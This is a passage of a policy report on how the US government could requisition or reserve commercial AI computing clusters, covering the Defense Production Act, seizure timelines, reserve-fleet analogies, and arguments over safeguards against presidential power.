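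The government would thus have some of the cluster working after four weeks and nearly all of it after six to ten. It could save about ten days by making the developer leave its data behind. If its work did not need one large cluster, it could save more time by accepting idle chips in several places. If the company took the full three weeks to answer the order, every later step would be delayed by about nine days.

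### With a company that sues

In this version, the president orders officials to take possession of the cluster. The company sues immediately, and most of its engineers resign. The timetable depends on the courts leaving the seizure in force while they consider the lawsuit, as they did for most of the steel case. If a judge blocked the seizure on the first day, the government would not gain control of the cluster.

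| Date | What happens | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Officials take possession and guards arrive; the company sues | Precedent: the steel seizure took effect within hours |
| 5 January | Officials cut the outside connection so that nobody can lock or erase the machines remotely | Estimate |
| 7 January | Most of the engineers resign | Precedent: three days for the threat at OpenAI |
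| 16 January | Officials obtain the main passwords | Precedent: twelve days in San Francisco |
| 25 January | A district judge rules against the government, but an appeals court suspends the ruling | Precedent: three weeks in the steel case |
| 8 February | A replacement contractor takes over | Estimate: five weeks, since the Army needed more than a month at S. A. Woods |
| 28 February | The Supreme Court rules | Precedent: 55 days in the steel case |
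| 6 April | The contractor runs the first government jobs | Estimate: three times the 19 days at Colossus 1 |
| July | The cluster can train a large model reliably | Estimate |

The last two dates are the least certain. A rival cloud company with the same equipment might start work in March and could give many of the software tasks to AI agents. An inexperienced contractor with no documentation might still be struggling in the fall. If a few key engineers agreed to stay, that could save more time than any court order.

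On these dates, the Supreme Court would rule more than a month before the government ran its first job. If the government lost, it would return the cluster without ever having used it, after depriving the developer of it for eight weeks. A president who only wanted to stop the developer's work would have succeeded by 5 January, but one who wanted the computing power would usually do better to send a rated order to a more cooperative company instead.

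## Could governments get the computing power without compulsion, and should they prepare to compel it?

A government with money and a few months' notice can probably get a large cluster without compelling anyone. SpaceX, for example, expected to hand over Colossus 1 within about eight weeks under an ordinary rental contract. Compulsion becomes useful when the need is sudden, when the owner refuses, or when the government wants to shut the machines down rather than use them.

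### Renting the capacity

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington think tank. At 2026 rental prices, that would rent three to six clusters like the example for a year. But the Pentagon would have to accept the market price or wait its turn, and the market changes quickly. In May, the think tank CNAS (2026) said chip manufacturing was increasingly limiting new capacity. By late November, there were reports of unsold servers and falling rental prices.

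Letting companies build data centers on military land does not guarantee the government use of them. Wilkins (2026) reported in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that in November the Army offered land at nine bases to developers who would build data centers with their own power plants. The Air Force runs a similar program and says it is "neither requiring nor guaranteeing" that it will use the machines (Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*). These leases would be more useful in a war if they gave the military priority use of the chips.

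### Agreements between competitors

Several cloud companies together could fill a government order with less disruption than one company alone. If the example cloud company gave up its 100,000 chips, its competitors might have room for the displaced developer. But competitors who share information about spare capacity and divide up customers risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects them if they do this under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. It also gives them a defense if emergency action under the agreement makes them break a contract.

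*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) describes how a section 708 agreement worked during the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2020 FEMA, the federal disaster agency, sponsored an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies. The attorney general first had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work. Companies were protected only for activities that FEMA approved, and FEMA used an exemption to keep the meetings closed. Baker considers section 708 so confusing that it deters use. He finds no apparent record of its use before 2020, but overlooks the Maritime Administration's long-standing section 708 agreements with shipping companies.

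Section 708 has no expiry date, so it would remain in force even if the rest of the Act lapsed on 11 December. President Trump may have prepared to use it for weapons. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026, he found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Section 708 requires a finding in these words before the government can consult companies about an agreement. There is no public sign of a similar finding for computing power, and any company could decline to join an agreement.

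### Shares and subsidies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which it paid out of grants already promised to the company. It took no board seat and agreed, with limited exceptions, to vote with Intel's directors. A similar stake in a cloud company would give the government no right to use the company's machines. If the company were worth $2 trillion, a 10% stake would also cost $200 billion, at least twenty times the price of the example cluster.

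The "golden share" that the government obtained in U.S. Steel in June 2025 is a better model. It lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants. A golden share in a cloud company could let the president block it from selling a cluster or moving chips abroad, but not order it to run a particular job.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government help companies expand production with loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. On 20 April 2026, Trump issued five determinations that allow the Energy Department to use this power for the electricity grid, coal, natural gas, petroleum and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a local blog post, says that the last category includes data centers. The Federation of American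 Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes it as a catch-all for energy projects and does not mention data centers, so it is safer to assume that the money is mainly for data centers' power supply.

The determinations do not require companies to do anything (Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*). They waived the findings that Title III normally requires, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Invokes War Powers*. By October, some of the money was funding a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026)).

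Title III has never had enough money to buy much computing power. Congress gave its fund at least $4.4 billion from 2020 to 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. That is about half the cost of the example cluster. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, nearly 100 times the 2026 amount, but most of the request depends on a separate budget bill.

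Subsidies might achieve more if the government attached conditions to them. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* proposes federal help with energy and permits for data centers in return for better security. The government could ask for emergency access in return for the same help. Electricity is valuable enough to bargain with. Sofi's *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (2026) notes that developers plan 48.5 gigawatts of data centers in the PJM grid region alone, about 30% of the region's peak demand in summer 2025.

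### How the Pentagon reserves airliners

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which dates from the early 1950s, lets the Pentagon call on commercial aircraft it doesn't own. Airlines promise particular planes, with at least four crews for each. In return, they can compete for the military's peacetime passenger and cargo business, and airlines that promise more aircraft can get a larger share. The government can also insure the planes against war damage, which commercial insurers often exclude.

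The Pentagon can activate the fleet in three stages. Airlines keep operating and maintaining their planes, while the military decides where the planes fly. The last column of the table shows a possible equivalent for AI chips.

| Stage | Situation | Time to have aircraft ready | Possible computing equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Regional crisis or disaster | 24 hours | Idle chips, and chips rented to customers who accept interruptions |
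| II | Major war in one region | 24 hours | A fixed share of each company's rental capacity |
| III | National mobilization | 48 hours | Whole clusters, including ones that developers are using |

The Pentagon has activated the fleet only three times: for the wars against Iraq in 1990–91 and 2003, and for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. In 2021 it used Stage I to call up 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees onward from bases in safer countries, which freed military planes for the dangerous flights in and out of Kabul. This was a fairly easy test, because international travel had not recovered from the pandemic and airlines had long-haul planes to spare.

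Cloud companies already sell something like Stage I capacity. Amazon's "spot" customers pay less for machines that Amazon can take back on two minutes' notice. Stage III would be the hardest part. Cloud companies would have to write the government's claim into their contracts with developers, who would probably demand a discount for that risk.

### Proposals for a computing reserve

The US government has had a plan for a computing reserve since October 2021. In March 2020, companies, universities and federal laboratories had formed a consortium to pool supercomputers for COVID-19 research. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) reports that the consortium supported more than 100 projects but delayed other research and could handle only work that researchers were free to publish. The council therefore proposed a permanent reserve, modeled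 partly on the air fleet, with agreements signed in advance and at least one exercise a year.

The council put the cost of an office and a software platform at $4 million a year. The machines would cost far more. Agencies would buy about 20% more capacity than they normally needed, and computing centers could use the extra in ordinary times if they promised to give up a much larger share in an emergency. Paying for the same margin at the example cluster would cost the government $1.6 billion to $2 billion. Agencies have since held a tabletop exercise and, in March 2025, a workshop, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, but they are still a long way from a working reserve of AI chips.

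Two proposals from 2026 are closer to what the military would need. Carroll (2026), a Space Force major, suggests in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* that the military run classified work on commercial chips in an emergency, using software to keep it separate from other customers' work. Carroll opposes stockpiling chips because they would sit idle between crises, and concedes that software controls are not foolproof. The Special Competitive Studies Project proposes that the Pentagon secure and certify commercial data centers in peacetime. That would cost more, but it addresses the slowest step in taking over a cluster, preparing it for classified work.

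The Special Competitive Studies Project bases its case on the 2026 war with Iran, when use of the Pentagon's Maven targeting system peaked at 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). About 230 chips, or 0.2% of the example cluster, could handle that load if each processed 1,000 tokens a second. A war with China might need far more, especially if the military had to retrain its models. But judging by the Iran figures, chips approved for secret work are likely to run short long before chips in general do.

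Cloud companies would also need a better reason to join than airlines do. Four companies share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, which is capped at $9 billion over several years, while Amazon's cloud business alone took in more than $100 billion in 2024. The government might therefore have to pay a retainer. Breaking Defense's *How private capital and allied investment can refill America's empty shelves* (2025) points to the Maritime Security Program, which pays shipping companies to keep vessels available for war. That program has cost roughly $300 million a year for about 60 ships. For the example cluster, a retainer of 5% of the lowest rental price would come to about $240 million a year, and the government would also pay full rent whenever it used the cluster.

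### The case for stronger powers

Baker's main argument is that Congress should settle disputes over the Defense Production Act before a crisis. The Act's allocation power is so broad, and presidents have used it so little, that nobody knows how far it reaches. In a crisis, an official might hesitate to use it, and a company might sue. One disputed point is whether the government can make a company accept a contract for something it does not normally sell. Baker would keep allocation for emergencies, such as a war or a sudden AI breakthrough by another country. He is arguing for clearer powers more than for larger ones, and clarification could narrow them.

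Military writers emphasize how much modern forces depend on computing. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warned that a shortfall "could be catastrophic". Critics can reply that this is a reason to buy more capacity in peacetime. Even then, the government would want some way to get more, because the reserve might be too small or an enemy might destroy part of it.

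Other writers expect the government to take charge of advanced AI regardless of current law. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts like those it has with aircraft manufacturers. In one version of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power from weaker American companies to the leading one, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. Title I of the Act might allow the president to redirect rented capacity, but it would be a poor basis for forcing companies to sell chips they normally keep. Supporters of such a project can argue that if it is coming anyway, Congress should set the rules first.

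The safety argument is narrower. Existing US powers are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous AI system, and a new law could let the government halt a training run or disconnect a model. Opponents can answer that copies may keep running elsewhere and officials may misjudge the danger, but a mistaken pause of a few days does much less harm than a mistaken seizure.

### The case against them

Opponents can argue that governments could end up using a wartime law on computing power for ordinary shortages, as has happened with the Defense Production Act. Congress widened the Act's definition of national defense at least four times between 1980 and 2009. The Hudson Institute lists uses of the Act for baby formula, fire hoses and solar panels, and finds no comprehensive study of whether it has strengthened the defense industry. Grabow, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Act "a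 general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

Defenders of the Act can reply that many of the disputed uses were subsidies under Title III, which do not force anyone to sell. But the 2026 threat to make Anthropic drop its usage restrictions did involve compulsion, and it arose from a contract dispute rather than a shortage.

Investors might also charge more to finance clusters that the government could take. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, according to CNAS. If the risk of requisition led investors to demand a return one percentage point higher, the extra cost would be almost $7 billion a year, about enough to rent the example cluster for a year. There is no evidence yet of an effect this large, and a firm promise of market-rate compensation would reduce it.

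Some companies could build abroad instead. They would not necessarily be safer there, because Britain, France and Taiwan have broader requisition laws than the United States, and American companies would still be subject to U.S. law. A country with few clusters of its own, such as one trying to attract its first large data center, has more to lose from a reputation for seizing property.

Rival states might read a requisition as preparation for war, or as an attempt to win permanent control of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would respond to such an attempt with sabotage and, if necessary, attacks on data centers. Even a Fox News opinion piece in favor of a giant military supercomputer accepts that building one would speed up an arms race. Supporters of stronger powers can point out that China revised its own mobilization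 law in 2026 without waiting for the US Congress to act first. An unused legal power is also less provocative than a government project that is already taking up chips.

The most serious objection is that a US president could gain control of most of the world's AI computing power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials to seize power, and that advanced AI could replace many of these people. A president who had requisitioned the largest clusters would be in a strong position to attempt such a coup.

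Supporters reply that a few companies already hold most of this computing power, and that a president is at least elected. But those companies compete with one another and have to obey courts and regulators. A general requisition would put their machines under the president, who also commands the army.

### What safeguards could do

Baker lists the Defense Production Act's existing protections, including expiry dates, fair market prices and access to federal courts. He also wants faster and more detailed reports to Congress in emergencies. Joel Dodge, who proposed using the Act to build a public cloud, has suggested turning the committee that coordinates its use into a real planning body (Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*).

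A time limit is the simplest addition, and H.R. 7688 contains one for control of civilian distribution. It works better for coal mines than for AI chips, because even 30 days on the example cluster is enough to train a powerful model, which the government could keep after returning the chips. To prevent this, the law would also have to specify what the government may train and what it must delete.

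Requiring a vote in Congress would be a stronger check if the power ended automatically without one. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019, would have ended new national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Under a similar rule in 1952, Truman would have lost the steel mills when Congress ignored his messages. The president could still act first and seek approval afterward, as British ministers must, which answers the usual objection that Congress may be unable to meet during an attack.

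Courts moved too slowly to help the steel companies at first. Baker praises the government's reviews of foreign investment for their deadlines, which are measured in days. Congress could make courts more useful by setting similar deadlines for judges, though it could not easily make them less deferential to a president in wartime.

None of these measures directly limits how much computing power the president could hold at once. Congress could cap it, for example by requiring a separate act before the government takes more than 5% of the country's AI chips. At the end of 2025, that limit would have allowed about two clusters the size of the example. Congress could also allow a dangerous system to be paused quickly for a few days, but require a vote before the government uses a cluster for its own work.
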